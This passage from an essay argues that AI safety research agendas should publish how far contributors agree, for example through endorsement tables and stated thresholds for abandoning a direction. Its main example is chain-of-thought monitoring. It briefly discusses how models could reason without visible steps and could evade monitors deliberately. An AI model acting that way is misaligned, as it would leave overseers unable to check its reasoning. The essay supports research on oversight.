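Contributors to an agenda that sets priorities could divide 100 points among the research directions. Suppose two directions each average 10 points. Everyone gives 10 points to the first, while a fifth of contributors give 50 to the second and the rest give it none. A funder might reasonably pay for a pilot of the second, because some experts think it deserves half the budget, and ask the others why they gave it none. However, contributors may favour their own field, and the scores depend on how the organisers divide up the subject, because a direction split into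 three entries may collect more points than it would as one.

Numbers alone can't represent some disputes. Korbak and colleagues warned that training a model's reasoning directly, for example by rewarding valid steps, could make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches decisions. They also thought it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of such training could make models much safer. Two authors with opposing views could each have written a signed half-page on this trade-off. This would be a small adversarial collaboration, and it would take more time than the other remedies because each writer has to answer the other. The vote should appear above the two statements to limit false balance.

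Authors could also state in advance what result would make them abandon a direction. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) moves towards this by inviting readers to bet on its assumptions in linked prediction markets. Prices in these markets reflect how likely traders think an outcome is, so they can show when traders lose confidence in an assumption, but not whether the authors have. Prices are also easy to move when a market has few traders.

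A stated result would be useful now for chain-of-thought monitoring. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), recent models' growing ability to work without a chain of thought already casts doubt on the method's future. The paper also found that training models specifically to keep their reasoning monitorable helped, though nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. Readers cannot tell how many of the 41 authors who signed in July 2025 would still sign.

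Suppose each author had said they would stop recommending investment in monitoring once a model could, without visible reasoning, complete tasks that take a person a certain amount of time. If 10 had said ten minutes, 20 one hour and 11 a full day, only 11 of the 41 would still support the recommendation after a model reached one hour. The drawback is that authors may choose a poor threshold and later have good reasons to ignore it. They could still change their minds, but they would have to explain why.

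If organisers have time for only one of these remedies, they should choose the endorsement table. It takes little work, and it shows when a conclusion has less support than its premises and which disputes deserve paired sections or a stated result.

### The case for leaving disputes out

Many researchers would reply that an agenda exists to coordinate work. The Singapore Conference on AI argued on its page about the 2025 text that the field needs research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable, and prioritised". Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for newcomers and made each question roughly the size of a dissertation. A student choosing among 200 questions needs a clear problem and some background reading. A table of other people's doubts could discourage them. People can also work well together on a problem without agreeing on why it matters.

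Agendas seem to influence research. Three months after Korbak and colleagues called for ways to measure monitorability, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) repeated their argument that the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning is fragile and proposed two inexpensive measures: whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and whether it contains what a reader would need to reproduce the answer. The later researchers did not need to know how the agenda's 41 authors would have voted.

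This is a good argument for keeping most of an agenda simple. Readers don't need an endorsement count for each of 200 open questions, because a question commits its authors to very little. The argument is weaker for claims about where money should go or what companies and governments should do. A student about to spend four years on a method would want to know if half the signatories expected it to fail. Hidden disputes can also hurt coordination, because researchers may all pursue the direction with the most famous supporters while nobody tests the assumption those supporters disagree about.

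Publishing a split on one claim can make support for the others more credible, since readers can see that contributors were free to object, though organisers may worry that it would weaken the agenda's message. If 95 of 100 contributors supported shared reporting of AI incidents and 40 supported guardrails made from non-agentic AI, a government would have a stronger case for starting with incident reporting. Participants at the two-day 2026 conference in Singapore could have voted privately on 30 priorities in about 15 minutes.
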